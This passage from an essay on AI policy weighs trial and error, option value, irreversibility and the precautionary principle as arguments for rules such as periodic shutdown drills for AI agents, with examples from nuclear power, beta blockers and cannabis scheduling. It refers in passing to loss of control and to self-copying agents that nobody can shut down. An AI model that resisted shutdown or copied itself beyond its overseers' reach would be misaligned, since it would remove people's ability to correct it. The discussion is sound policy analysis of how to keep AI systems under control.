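Jackson and colleagues explain why risk models for catastrophes are hard to validate. Experts normally compare a model's predictions with what happened, but these catastrophes have not happened, and the model is meant to help avoid them. Precursor events are also poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions and checking whether the same measures help most in each, even if the estimates of total risk are far apart. If models that differ in almost every other respect all rank shutdown drills highly, lawmakers have a fair reason to require them,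 although the models could still share the same mistake.

### Trial and error

The debate over learning from mistakes with dangerous technology is older than the worry about AI. In 1980 the philosopher Robert Goodin, writing against nuclear power, set two conditions for relying on trial and error. People need good reason to believe that any errors will be small, and they must be able to recognise and correct them promptly. He thought nuclear power failed both conditions, since a reactor accident could be enormous and the harm from leaking waste might not appear for decades.

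The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky replied in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that refusing to try anything until it is proven safe also leads to deaths, because new technologies prevent old harms and money spent guarding against imagined dangers can't be spent on real ones. He saw trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid big ones, because people who never make small mistakes don't learn how to cope with large ones.

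Medicine has evidence that both waiting and early use can harm patients. When American regulators approved the beta blocker timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, officials expected it to save thousands of lives a year. Critics pointed out that each year of waiting had therefore led to about as many deaths. But British doctors had prescribed another beta blocker, practolol, in the early 1970s, and it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens before its manufacturer withdrew it. Doctors took several years to notice the connection.

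Wildavsky thought precaution made sense when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he thought they should build up a general ability to recover. Loss of control is an awkward case for both him and Goodin. Goodin would rule out trial and error because the errors may be large and uncorrectable. Wildavsky would advise relying on recovery because nobody can predict the danger well, but recovery may be impossible. A precursor rule avoids some of this conflict because people can make their mistakes on drills, where errors are small and come to light within minutes.

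### Delay and bans can both be permanent

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution, even from someone who doesn't mind risk. They were writing about land development, such as flooding a valley behind a dam.

Suppose a dam would earn 10 in its first decade. After that, people will know whether the valley is worth 50 more with the dam or 50 more without it, and today the two seem equally likely. Building now is worth 10 on average, which is better than never building. If the planner waits, the first decade earns nothing, but the planner can then build only if the valley is worth more with the dam. Waiting is therefore worth half of 50, or 25. The planner should wait, because building now would give up the chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

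Publishing a powerful AI model for anyone to download is like building the dam, because nobody can recall the copies. A temporary ban on publishing it keeps both choices open, so Arrow and Fisher's argument supports the ban if people are likely to learn something useful in the meantime.

People who want to delay regulation also appeal to option value, but waiting preserves options only if lawmakers can still act later. In the meantime, hospitals and banks may come to depend on agents that nobody knows how to shut down, and the companies that make them may grow powerful enough to block a law. People might then be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to reverse an outcome that nobody would have chosen.

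Early rules can be just as hard to undo. In 1970 the US Congress provisionally put cannabis in the strictest category of illegal drugs while a commission studied it. In 1972 the commission recommended that possessing small amounts for personal use should no longer be a crime. President Nixon rejected the advice, and cannabis stayed in that category for more than fifty years. The classification also made it difficult to do the research that might have changed it. A ban on AI agents that can copy themselves might, in the same way, stop researchers from finding out which of those agents are dangerous. Treaties are even harder to undo, because changing one may require every member's agreement.

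The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because every choice, including doing nothing, carries risks, so the principle would forbid them all. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defended a narrower version, under which governments should take special measures against a catastrophic worst case even if they can't reliably estimate its probability. They should still consider what the measures cost, choose the cheapest ones that work, and check whether those measures carry catastrophic risks of their own.

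On this principle, the shutdown drill is easy to justify. It interrupts a developer's service for a few minutes a month, so little is lost if its link to disaster turns out to be weak. Banning every agent that can copy itself is much harder to justify, because many of the most useful agents may have that ability and countries that obeyed the ban might leave the most advanced systems to countries that didn't.

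Legislators can make an early rule easier to undo by giving it an expiry date. They might have the drill rule lapse after three years unless they renew it, which would make them look at the results. But three years without a disaster is likely whether or not the drills work, and opponents could cite that record as a reason to let the rule lapse. It would be safer to let only the details expire, such as the ten minutes and the thirty days, and keep the duty to show that the system can be stopped.
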